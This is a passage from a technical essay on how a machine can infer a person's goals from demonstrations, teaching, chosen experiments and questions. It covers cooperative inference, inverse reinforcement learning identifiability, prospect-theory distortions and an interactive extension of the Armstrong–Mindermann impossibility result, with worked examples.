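5. The pragmatic machine applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities. For β = 1 they are 0.71 and 0.39, which gives the wide shape a probability of 0.31. For β = 10 they are almost 1 and about 0.01, which gives 0.95.

The ambiguity disappears in the third step. A literal person who wants the tall shape doesn't mind where her block goes, but a pedagogic person prefers to start on top, because the imagined machine is then less likely to spoil the shape. A block at the side therefore suggests that a pedagogic person wants the wide shape.

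| What the machine assumes about Ruth | Probability of the wide shape after a side block | The machine's own block |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, perfectly rational | 0.33 | Top |
| Pedagogic, β = 1 | 0.31 | Top |
| Pedagogic, β = 10 | 0.95 | Side |
| Pedagogic, perfectly rational | 1 | Side |

As with her walk on the pavement, Ruth does the same thing in every row, so the additional information comes entirely from the response model. With these numbers, the machine switches from the wrong shape to the right one when its assumed β for Ruth rises above about 2.7. It can't tell from her one block which β is correct, or whether she is teaching at all.

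### How rational the person has to be

The result also depends on β_M, which describes the literal machine that Ruth is supposed to imagine. It doesn't describe the machine she is working with, which picks the action it expects to be best.

Suppose the literal machine never made mistakes. With b below 1/3, it would build the tall shape whatever Ruth did. She would expect 0 points from either placement if she wanted the wide shape and 2 from either if she wanted the tall one. She would have no reason to prefer either placement, so the pragmatic machine would learn nothing from her choice. Ruth can teach in this example only because she expects the literal machine to sometimes make mistakes.

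As those mistakes become rarer, x shrinks roughly as e^(−κβ_M), where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b), or 0.67 when b = 0.2. Ruth's β then has to grow exponentially for her choice to remain as informative. With β_M = 1, a β of about 10 is enough to bring the machine to 0.95. With β_M = 10, her two options differ by only 0.0025 points, so she needs a β of about 1,700, which is more care than anyone takes in choosing blocks.

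Too much noise is also a problem. If the imagined machine responds almost at random, someone who wants the tall shape gains little by starting on top, and her β has to grow in proportion to 1/β_M. The exponential requirement arises only when b is below 1/3, but in that range the literal machine builds the wrong shape and teaching is most needed.

### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games, which they call action-separable, in which a single action settles the matter. These games meet two conditions when both players are taken to the limit of perfect rationality:

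- Every goal has its own best teaching actions, and none of these is a best teaching action for any other goal.
- Teaching costs nothing. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as they would have if the machine had known the goal from the start.

They prove that in such a game, one round of reasoning, which starts with a literal person and ends with a pragmatic machine, is enough to produce an optimal pair of policies.

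To prove this, suppose the person takes one of the teaching actions for her goal. No perfectly rational person with a different goal would have taken it, so Bayes' rule gives her true goal a probability of 1. From then on the machine acts as if it had been told the goal. Since teaching did not reduce their payoff, the pair get the same payoff as a fully informed pair, which is the highest possible. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, because they share one payoff and it is already at its maximum. The two policies are therefore both optimal and an equilibrium.

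The block game qualifies. Ruth starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, and either way the pair can earn the full 2 points. The game with paperclips and staples fails both conditions. Ruth had infinitely many possible values of θ but only three actions, and one action can never fully separate more goals than there are actions to choose from. Teaching also earned her slightly less on her own items. Lazarski and Fisac give a fast procedure that checks whether a game qualifies, but they leave for later work the games in which an action only narrows down the goals.

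They call the machine corrigible because Ruth can get the shape she wants whatever the machine believed at first, and they offer this responsiveness as a reply to critics of pragmatic machines. The word usually means, more broadly, that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off. Even the narrower property holds only in the limit of perfect rationality. For example, if b is 0.01 instead of 0.2, and β is again 10 and β_M is 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape only to about 0.02.

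The machine in this example also knows in advance that Ruth wants one of two shapes and doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. The analysis leaves out other actions, such as placing a block far away from the rest, because they are very unlikely under either goal. Lazarski and Fisac expect that a machine that saw such an action would typically lose confidence and do nothing. That seems sensible, but Ruth might be starting a third shape that the machine had never considered.

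No people took part in the study, and its graphs come from the same formulas as its proofs. People do change their demonstrations when they teach, but not always as a formula predicts. In the grid experiment by Ho and colleagues, the model predicted no difference between showing and doing for the goal at the lower right. Participants who were showing still swerved on their way to it more often than those who were doing, in an average of 0.83 trials compared with 0.26. The researchers suggest that participants swerved to signal a direct route to that goal. A machine that relied on their model would not have been able to interpret the swerving.

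### Which goals can teaching separate?

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) presents a more general theory of cooperative communication, which addresses when a teacher and a learner who reason about each other can tell all the possibilities apart. The theory starts from a table that both of them know. In the simplest reading, the table gives the probability that someone with each goal would take each action if they were not teaching. This is the table for the block game:

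| Action | Wide shape | Tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 1/2 |
| Top | 0 | 1/2 |

If both goals are equally likely beforehand, this table is the same as the one for the pavement and the grass. Each round of reasoning divides each row by its total and then each column by its total, and the probability of the wide shape after a block at the side again rises from 2/3 towards 1. Lazarski and Fisac need only one round because their perfectly rational teacher always takes the best action, while the teacher here chooses each action in proportion to how well it informs the machine.

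For tables with as many actions as goals and equal starting probabilities, Yang and colleagues prove exactly when this process ends with every goal distinguishable from the others. This happens when there is only one way to match each goal with a different action that someone with that goal might take. If there are several ways, some confusion remains however long the teacher and learner reason about each other. The block game has only one, since nobody who wants the wide shape starts on top.

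Perfect teaching depends on the zero in the table. Suppose a literal Ruth who wants the wide shape puts her block on top by mistake once in a hundred times. There are now two possible matchings, and after endless rounds of reasoning, the probability of the wide shape given a block at the side is only about 0.91. A noisily rational person with a finite β has some chance of taking every action, so her table has no zeros. Under this theory, the standard model of human choice therefore rules out perfect teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reach certainty because they let β grow without limit.

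Teaching also can't separate goals that would produce the same behaviour if the person weren't teaching. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) gives an example with three goals, two of which fit the same actions. The learner identifies the teacher's goal two thirds of the time on average, because it can only guess between those two. Their columns start out identical, and rescaling the rows and columns keeps them identical. Teaching can magnify a difference in how people with different goals would act anyway, but where there is no difference, the teacher and learner need a code they agreed on beforehand.

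When the teacher can give many examples, the main benefit of teaching is speed. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, prove that a learner with a cooperative teacher converges on the truth if they use the same table of likelihoods, the teacher knows the learner's prior, and no two hypotheses have proportional columns in the table. An older theorem shows that an ordinary Bayesian learner, who treats the examples as random draws, also converges if no two columns are proportional. In simulations, the cooperative learner usually converged faster. For square tables with more than 17 hypotheses, it had the higher average rate of convergence in all of the hundred million random tables tested at each size.

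In this setting, then, a learner can identify from teaching only what it could also identify from enough observation. Teaching can even be less reliable. The ordinary learner reaches the truth from any prior that doesn't exclude it, but in the simulations, a cooperative learner sometimes settled permanently on a wrong answer when its prior differed from the one the teacher assumed. The failure rate rose roughly in proportion to the difference.

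How much a mismatch matters depends on how consistently the teacher and learner choose their best options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, prove that small differences between the teacher's table and the learner's do little harm if their choices stay probabilistic. As each side moves towards always taking its best option, the signals become a one-to-one code. This is ideal when the tables agree, but it magnifies any disagreement, and the two sides can misunderstand each other completely if they favour different matchings. The perfectly rational players in the one-round theorem are at this extreme. They reach certainty after one action, but a machine with the wrong response model could become just as certain of the wrong goal.

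A teacher also must track what the learner already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied teachers who show a learner pairs of examples and indicate which is better. When a learner chooses its own pairs, each answer yields at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher who knows the target can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the possibilities. In simulations, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner's beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing for itself.

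Part of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they repeated things the learner already knew. The learner recovered some of the loss by showing the current teacher a pair that corrected what the teacher thought it believed. Mirenzi and Admoni tested this with 101 people, who alternated with a simulated teacher. By the end, the corrections had brought the learner closer to the true reward than either silence or a plain summary of its beliefs. But in the rounds the participants taught, the corrections improved only on silence, not on the plain summary.

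## What do well-chosen questions and tests reveal?

Roadworks might show whether the bakery draws Ruth, but a machine that could close streets wouldn't have to wait for them. Amin and Singh studied how much a machine can learn when it chooses the environments in which it observes someone act. In the most favourable case, the machine controls where every action leads and can recover the reward function to any accuracy, apart from the representational ambiguity that no observation removes.

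### Locating every value with gambles

Suppose the machine could rebuild Ruth's town each evening and see what she would do at every place in it. It first looks for the places she likes best and least. It links the places in pairs, and at each place Ruth can either stay or go to its partner. If she stays in the bakery when she could go to the park, the bakery is worth at least as much to her as the park. The machine can compare every pair in one rebuilt town, and it keeps only the preferred place from each pair for the next round. With d places, it finds the best one after about log₂ d rounds. It finds the worst by keeping the less preferred place from each pair instead.

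The machine then gives the worst place a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, and makes both impossible to leave. In any other place, Ruth can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best place with probability q and to the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth q, so her current place is worth at most q if she takes it and at least q if she stays.

Each answer halves the range of possible values. If the bakery is worth 0.3, Ruth takes a gamble with q = 0.5, so the value lies below 0.5. She refuses one with q = 0.25, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. After seven answers the range is less than 0.01 wide. The machine can run this search for all the places at once, with a different q at each.

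Bringing every error below ε therefore takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. For 1,000 places and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 27: ten to find the best place, ten to find the worst and seven rounds of gambles. This number understates the work, because each experiment rebuilds the town and involves many choices. The 27 experiments require about 9,000 comparisons, and the machine has to see the result of every one.

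Amin and Singh also assume that Ruth always acts optimally, and the search depends on this. Suppose the bakery is worth 0.6, but she mistakenly takes the first gamble, with q = 0.5. The machine permanently rules out every value above 0.5. Even if she answers every later question correctly, its estimate can only rise towards 0.5.

### Choosing mazes

Because nobody can rebuild a town at will, Amin and Singh also tested a machine that could only move walls. A simulated agent lived on a 10 × 10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After each maze, the machine kept the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal. It then chose the next maze to rule out as many of these functions as possible if the agent gave the least informative response.

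With a single maze, the best of the standard methods tested still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points. The largest error was 0.97 after 25 random mazes, about the full value of one of the smaller rewards, and 0.27 after 25 chosen mazes. Sixteen chosen mazes did as well as 25 random ones. The random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because they repeatedly presented the same kinds of choice.

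The machine's method is greedy, since it looks only one maze ahead. Amin and Singh prove that it doesn't need many more mazes than the best possible strategy. If that strategy can rule out a certain volume of reward functions with n mazes, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume with at most n ln(V/ε) mazes, where V is the starting volume. Their program only approximated the greedy choice, by comparing ten sampled mazes in each round. The agent was again perfectly rational.

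### Two environments for a noisy person

Noise can make the problem easier if the machine knows exactly what kind of noise it is. A perfectly rational person shows only which action is best, while a noisy one also shows by how much, because she makes costly mistakes less often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this to work out exactly what one environment leaves open. They assume the variant of the noisily rational model in which people allow for the noise in their own later choices. If the person takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the rewards that fit her behaviour are

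r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the amount of noise, or 1/β, γ is the discount on later rewards, and T gives the probability of each next state. The function v gives the total value of being in each state, and it can take any values. Setting v to zero gives the reward from the first section under which Ruth turns left for the sake of turning left.

Observing her in one environment therefore leaves one number undetermined for each state. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so her behaviour provides only three independent values per state, or 300 in total, which leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

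Suppose the machine sees the same person in a second environment. The formula applies there too, with a new v but the same r. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the value of each state in each environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations fix the reward up to an added constant. Sometimes a difference in the person's patience between the two is enough.

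Amin and Singh could recover rewards only up to a constant and a change of scale, whereas Cao and colleagues also recover the scale. They get the scale from λ, which they assume the machine knows. If the machine used a λ twice the true value, it would infer rewards twice as large, and these would fit Ruth's behavior in both environments perfectly. The added environment instead lets the machine separate Ruth's immediate rewards from the value of where her actions lead.

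It is hard to tell from Cao and colleagues' condition whether two particular environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a matrix rank check that a computer can do directly. They warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities T can make this check misleading.

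They also prove that some rewards stay hidden however many environments the machine tries. For example, nothing Ruth does affects whether it will rain tomorrow. Her behaviour can show that she would rather be indoors when it is wet, but not how much she dislikes wet days themselves, because adding the same penalty to every action on a wet day changes none of her choices. This does no harm as long as nobody can change the weather, but it would matter if the machine could control something that Ruth could not, such as the noise from a building site. Rolland and colleagues show that observations can sometimes be enough to find the best behaviour in a new environment even when they don't identify the reward.

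### Which question to ask

A question can offer Ruth choices that her surroundings never will, such as a dry evening without cake or a wet one with it. Questions also help when a person can't demonstrate what they want. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out that it is hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints, and harder still to score one numerically. They had a machine show people two possible ways of driving and ask which they preferred.

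Their machine constructs each pair so that the answer will rule out as much of the remaining set of reward functions as possible, much as Amin and Singh's machine chooses mazes. They prove a limit on how many questions it needs. In a driving simulation, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new ones. They then tried it with real people.

A question that the machine can't answer for itself may be just as hard for the person. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, therefore choose questions by information gain, which takes both kinds of uncertainty into account:

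gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal).

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the goal were known, because the person answers noisily.

Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to Ruth preferring cake to a bun by 2 units and to her preferring the bun by 2. With β = 1, she picks the one she prefers 88 per cent of the time, and her answer yields 0.47 bits of information. If the difference is only 0.2 units, she does so 55 per cent of the time, and her answer yields 0.007 bits. The machine can't predict her answer better than chance in either case, but it would need more than sixty of the harder questions to learn as much as it does from one easier question. In simulations and a study with users, Bıyık and colleagues found that their questions were easier to answer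 and that the machine learned faster. However, the machine uses the response model to estimate how easy a question is, so if it overestimates β, it will ask questions that are too hard.

Sometimes a machine can avoid asking. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to walk across the river and through the centre, but mentions neither because she thinks they are unavoidable. A machine whose map includes the metro might send her past both underground. For each map of the city that the tourist might have in mind, their method lists the places that every route would pass through. If one route can include all the listed places, the machine chooses it without asking. Otherwise, it works out which questions will settle what to include with the least expected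 effort. Tulli and colleagues assume that the tourist can always recognise correctly whether she wanted to visit a place, even if she couldn't have listed it beforehand.

### When no may mean too hard to check

People often respond to an assistant's proposals instead of its questions. A programmer may reject a sweeping change to a program because it is bad, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include both reasons in their response model. The probability that the user accepts is

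P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])),

where ΔV is how much better the proposal is than the current version, d is how far it departs from it, and g(d) is how much harder that makes it to check. The number ρ measures how much this effort puts the user off, and κ plays the role of β.

The machine does not always learn most from the proposals a user is likely to accept. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a proposal at distance t is better by t, but the effort of checking it subtracts t²/2. The user accepts half the time at t = 2, but the answer is most informative about ρ at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts about 17 per cent of the time. Small changes hardly test the user's patience, while the rejection of a very large one is so predictable that it reveals little. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative distance is one at which the user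 is more likely to reject the proposal than accept it.

They then tested a planner that calculates how each possible answer would change its next proposal. In a task with four possible goals and proposals that were hard to check, it reached the user's goal in 51.5 per cent of runs, compared with 21.5 per cent for the best planner that evaluated only its next proposal. When proposals were easy to check, it had no advantage.

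A second task allowed only two proposals. The planner always began with a less valuable one whose acceptance or rejection would suggest the user's goal, and it succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer succeeded about 55 per cent of the time. All the users were simulated and followed the same formula the planner used to interpret them.

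### What a comparison measures

Ruth's comparisons, like her walks, can't separate β from the scale of her rewards. If Δ is the difference in value between cake and a bun, she chooses the cake 88 per cent of the time when β is 1 and Δ is 2, and just as often when β is 2 and Δ is 1.

A second comparison helps if β stays the same. If she also chooses the bun over an apple 73 per cent of the time, βΔ is 2 for cake against bun and 1 for bun against apple, so Δ is twice as large for the first pair, whatever the value of β. But if she thinks harder about cake, and β is twice as high for that pair, Δ is the same for both.

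*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examines the same ambiguity in demonstrations. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy watching the cup. In the model, each feature i has a weight θ_i in the reward and its own reliability β_i, but the two appear only as a product. If the product is close to zero, the demonstrations can't show which of the two is small.

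The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it had learned.

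Most of that gain came from the researchers' assumption that people had attended to whichever feature the robot named. Their program therefore gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. Without the extra weight, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named a feature. When the program applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The requests did affect what people did, since most reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named. But the researchers had told everyone beforehand that all the features mattered, so the study couldn't show whether the method can identify someone who is indifferent to a feature. In the full method, a language model selects in advance the features a typical person is expected to care about, and the robot never asks about the rest.

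### Asking for a point of indifference

A better-designed question can remove β from the answer. The machine adjusts a gamble until Ruth chooses it over cake half the time, rather than recording how often she prefers cake to a fixed gamble. In the noisily rational model, this happens only when βΔ is zero. So if β is above zero, Δ must be zero and the cake is worth the same to her as the gamble, however carefully she chooses. If the gamble gives a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, the cake is worth 0.5 on the scale from worst to best.

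This requires much less than the full noisily rational model. Ruth's β can differ from one question to the next, and the exponential formula can be wrong. The machine needs to assume only that her noise is symmetric, so that she is equally likely to choose either of two equally valuable options, and that when one option is better, she chooses it more often than the other.

Repeating each question also keeps a single mistake from ruining the search. Suppose the cake is worth 0.6, the gamble 0.5, and β is 10 on this scale. Ruth then chooses correctly only 73 per cent of the time, but the majority of 25 answers is right more than 99 per cent of the time. This works only if she considers the question afresh each time instead of repeating her last answer.

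Symmetry is still a real restriction. If Ruth tends to choose whatever is familiar, like the defaults in Xing's model, she will choose each option half the time when the unfamiliar one is better. Similarly, users in Zhu and colleagues' model accept a proposal half the time when its benefit equals the effort of checking it, not when it is worth the same as what they already have.

### When people misjudge probabilities

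Gambles add another problem, because their value to Ruth depends on how she treats probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between two bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. The safer bet paid $25,000 whatever happened. The riskier one paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Sixty-eight per cent of the managers chose the safer bet.

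The researchers then changed both bets to pay nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. This takes the same amount away from each bet, so the difference in value between them stays the same for someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities. A noisily rational person with a fixed β would choose the safer bet as often as before. But 77 per cent of the managers now chose the riskier one.

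Tversky and Kahneman explain such choices by decision weights. People give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little, and a change from 99 per cent to certainty affects them more than a change from 10 to 11 per cent. For gains, they describe the weight of a probability p of the better outcome by the curve

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

If Ruth follows this curve, a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome is worth 0.42 to her, not 0.50. A machine that uses her point of indifference without correcting for this will make the following errors.

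| Chance of the best outcome at which Ruth is indifferent | Value the machine infers | Value according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 |

More questions don't help, because they would only make Amin and Singh's search settle on 0.50 more precisely. The errors can also change what the machine does for Ruth. If it values an outcome at 0.90 when the outcome is really worth 0.71, it will choose a guarantee of that outcome over an 80 per cent chance of the best one. This is a mistake only if the distortion is Ruth's error and not something she wants the machine to respect.

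The machine could try to estimate the weighting curve along with the values. But a value function, a weighting curve and a rule for noise make predictions only in combination, as Stott (2006) points out in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*. Stott fitted 256 combinations to experimental data and found that how well one component performed depended on the others. The values a machine infers may therefore depend on which curve and which kind of noise its designers picked.

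### Cancelling the distortion

In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* proposed a way of asking questions that makes the weights cancel. Suppose the machine is learning how much Ruth values free time in the evening. It offers her gambles on whether her train will be on time, without needing to know how likely she thinks that is.

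The machine first asks her how many free minutes x₁ would make two evenings equally good. One gives her x₁ minutes if the train is on time and 10 if it is late, and the other gives her 60 if it is on time and 30 if it is late. Say she answers 80. The machine then replaces the 60 with 80 and asks again, and she answers 105.

Let u be the value of free time, a the weight Ruth gives to the train being on time, and b the weight she gives to its being late. Her two answers imply that

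1. a u(80) + b u(10) = a u(60) + b u(30), so a[u(80) − u(60)] = b[u(30) − u(10)];
2. a u(105) + b u(10) = a u(80) + b u(30), so a[u(105) − u(80)] = b[u(30) − u(10)];
3. the right-hand sides are the same, so u(105) − u(80) = u(80) − u(60).

Going from 60 minutes to 80 is therefore worth as much to Ruth as going from 80 to 105. Each further minute is worth a little less, and the machine has learned this without knowing a or b. By repeating the process, it can build a scale with equal steps of value. The method also works with stated probabilities, and even with a gamble described only as "probably".

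Wakker and Deneffe tested the trade-off method on 54 students and junior doctors, who imagined choosing between operations that would affect how long they lived. A second experiment involved choices about money. People were more averse to risk with years of life than with money. A machine that assumed people weight outcomes by their probabilities would have inferred that the value of extra years falls off faster than the value of extra money. The trade-off method produced similar curves for both. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the difference in risk aversion to larger departures from ordinary probability weighting when lives were at stake.

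The method takes more questions than the usual methods, and its gambles are more complicated. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The method also needs an outcome that the machine can adjust by small amounts, such as minutes or money, so it is poorly suited to a choice between soup and a sandwich. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues later extended the method to measure how much more people mind losses than they enjoy equal gains, again without assuming a formula for the value curve.

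The weights cancel only if they stay the same between questions. If Ruth hears about a signal failure between her two answers, a and b change and the third line no longer follows. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, an outcome's weight also depends on whether it is the better or worse one in the gamble. The machine must therefore keep the order the same in both questions, as it does here by always giving her more time when the train is punctual.

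Wakker and Deneffe also assume that more is better. Ruth's points of indifference can't confirm this, because someone with exactly the opposite values would be indifferent at the same points. Amin and Singh's paired choices do rank the outcomes, but the ranking would be backwards if Ruth always picked the option she liked less.

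## Does the impossibility result survive interaction?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of a person's behaviour is consistent with every possible goal. The result also holds for interaction, because the theorem covers questions, lessons and corrections once the person's behaviour includes her responses to them. Interaction can still identify a goal, but only if the machine assumes something about how the person responds.

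### From watching to asking

The argument has four premises.

1. A state can contain the whole history up to that moment, as Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote. Instead of "Ruth is in the bakery", the state might be "Ruth is in the bakery, the machine has asked her twice about cake, and she knows it is trying to learn what she likes".
2. Unlimited interaction then reveals at most one function, π, which gives Ruth's response to every possible history. Her responses include answers, demonstrations, objections and silence. If she responds noisily, π gives the probability of each. A real machine would learn far less, since it can't ask the same first question twice.
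3. Ruth's goal θ and her response model m together produce this function, so π = m(θ). The model covers how carefully she chooses, whether she teaches, how she expects the machine to interpret her, and what she does when it gets her wrong.
4. Any other goal θ′ and response model m′ with m′(θ′) = π fit the interaction equally well.

The fourth premise holds however cleverly the machine chooses its questions. Suppose it asks x after history h, and Ruth responds y. The probability of that turn is

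P(x | h) × π(y | h, x),

and the probability of the whole conversation is the product over all its turns. The machine's program determines the first factor, and the goal enters only through π. Two pairs with the same π therefore give every conversation the same probability, so no conversation can count in favour of either.

By Theorem 1, every goal θ′ has a response model m′ that produces π, so the impossibility result carries over to interaction. Armstrong and Mindermann don't apply the theorem to questions or teaching, but this is a short inference from their framework because their proof doesn't depend on what the states contain. Their results about simplicity carry over for the same reason, again given a reasonable programming language.

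The argument would fail if the machine could observe something that depends on the goal but not on Ruth's responses, such as the reward itself.

### When interaction is enough

The theorem allows every conceivable response model. Suppose instead that the machine considers only a class M of them. Unlimited interaction can then identify every goal exactly when no two different goals yield the same π within M:

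if m(θ) = m′(θ′) for any m and m′ in M, then θ = θ′.

If two different goals yield the same π, no conversation can tell them apart. If no two goals do, all the pairs in M that produce Ruth's π share one goal, and a machine that knew π could find that goal without working out which of the remaining response models was hers.

The table applies this condition to choices between pairs of options. A person with a negative β is more likely to pick the option she values less.

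| Response models the machine allows | What unlimited questions leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisily rational, with a known β above zero | An added constant |
| Noisily rational, with any fixed β above zero | The constant and the scale |
| Noisily rational, with any fixed β except zero | The constant, the scale and which end of the scale is good |
| Every response model | Everything |

*Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) presents questioning as a game against an adversary, who may change the hidden preferences after any answer as long as the new ones fit every earlier answer. The questioner wins when only one possibility fits all the answers. The answers come from two people, and the questioner doesn't know who gave which, so each question adds an unknown as well as an answer. Questions to Ruth would also add unknowns if her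 reliability could differ from one question to the next.

Asking a different kind of question can sometimes reveal what comparisons can't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers people who judge a chatbot's answers with random errors that follow a bell curve. Each answer has an average quality and a spread. Comparisons between answers can't determine both, because adding the same amount to every average leaves every comparison unchanged. The paper proposes asking whether each answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds.

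Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and people say that an answer clears them 84 and 50 per cent of the time. The average must be 1, because half the judgements fall above the higher bar. The spread must also be 1, because the lower bar lies one standard deviation below the average. The two percentages identify the average and the spread, but only within the bell-curve model, which leaves out people who say yes whenever the quality falls below the negative of the bar. Such people would give the same percentages if the average were −1 and the spread were still 1.

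Logic puzzles about liars show how much a well-chosen question can reveal when M is small. Suppose Ruth either answers every yes-or-no question truthfully or lies every time. If the machine asks whether she wants cake, a truthful cake-lover and a lying cake-hater both say yes. The machine should instead ask, "Would you say yes if I asked whether you want cake?" The truthful cake-lover says yes again. The lying cake-hater would have said yes, so she lies and says no. A lying cake-lover would have said no, so she lies and says yes. A yes to the longer question therefore means that Ruth wants cake, whether or not she is a liar.

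Watching Ruth buy cake could not have achieved this. But the question works only because these liars also lie about their lies. It fails if M includes a cake-hater who answers every question as a truthful cake-lover would.

### Goals that no question can separate

The cake-hater illustrates a general pattern. Let σ be a rule that exchanges goals one for one, such as swapping each goal with its opposite. For any response model m, let m_σ be the model in which a person with goal σ(θ) responds exactly as a person with goal θ does under m. The class M is closed under σ if it contains m_σ whenever it contains m.

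If M is closed under σ, no query can separate θ from σ(θ). By definition, m_σ(σ(θ)) = m(θ), so the pairs (m, θ) and (m_σ, σ(θ)) produce the same π. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, in which a person wants the opposite and plans in reverse, is the case where σ negates every reward.

Answers can still rule out particular response models, but any answer that rules out m paired with θ also rules out m_σ paired with σ(θ), so the remaining pairs always include both goals or neither. Queries give the machine more observations, but they don't change which response models it started with.

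Giving the unlikely models a low probability helps only up to a point. Suppose the machine asks Ruth a hundred times whether she wants A or B, and she answers "A" 90 times. Before asking, the machine treated the two goals as equally likely. It gave a probability of 0.95 to her being sincere and 0.05 to her being contrary, meaning that she answers as a sincere person with the other goal would. Either kind of person gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time.

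Two explanations fit her answers well. Either Ruth is sincere and wants A, or she is contrary and wants B. Her answers are equally probable under both, so the odds between them remain 0.95 to 0.05. Her answers are about 10⁷⁶ times less probable under the other two explanations, so the machine can ignore those. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.95 to Ruth wanting A.

One "A" answer raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.86, two raise it to 0.939, and three raise it to 0.949. No number of further "A" answers would raise it past 0.95. If sincere and contrary people had been equally likely beforehand, the belief would have stayed at 0.5 throughout.

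A belief of 0.95 may be good enough for choosing lunch. Most people would say that thoroughly contrary people are much rarer than one in twenty, and they may well be right. The ceiling on the belief would then be higher, but it would still depend on an estimate of how common such people are, and that estimate would come from outside the conversation.

If the machine rules out the possibility that a person chooses against her own preferences, it can become certain of the wrong answer. For example, the search with gambles places every outcome on a scale from worst to best. Suppose the underpass is worth 0 to Ruth, the bakery 0.3 and the park 1, but she always chooses the option worth less to her.

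1. She chooses the underpass over the bakery and the bakery over the park. The machine concludes that the underpass is best and gives it a value of 1. It gives the park a value of 0.
2. It offers her a choice between the bakery and a gamble that leads to the underpass with probability q and to the park otherwise. The gamble is really worth 1 − q to her.
3. At q = 0.5 the gamble is worth 0.5, more than the bakery, so she stays in the bakery. The machine concludes that the bakery is worth at least 0.5.
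4. At q = 0.75 the gamble is worth 0.25, less than the bakery, so she takes it. The machine concludes that the bakery is worth at most 0.75.
5. Her choices switch at q = 0.7, where the gamble is worth 0.3, and the search closes in on 0.7.

The true values are 0, 0.3 and 1, but the machine infers 1, 0.7 and 0. Her choices are consistent with one another, so the search gives the machine no evidence of an error. It would then take her to the underpass, the worst of the three.

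### A signal needs a code

Teaching faces the same difficulty even when the person is perfectly sensible. Pressing a coloured button takes no effort and changes nothing by itself, so the machine can learn from it only what the two of them take it to mean. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours and reversing them are both stable codes that work perfectly, though matching seems more natural. If she expects the robot to bring the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should then bring red.

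A class of response models that contains both codes is closed under swapping the two goals. So the robot can't learn from the presses alone which object she wants, however often she presses blue.

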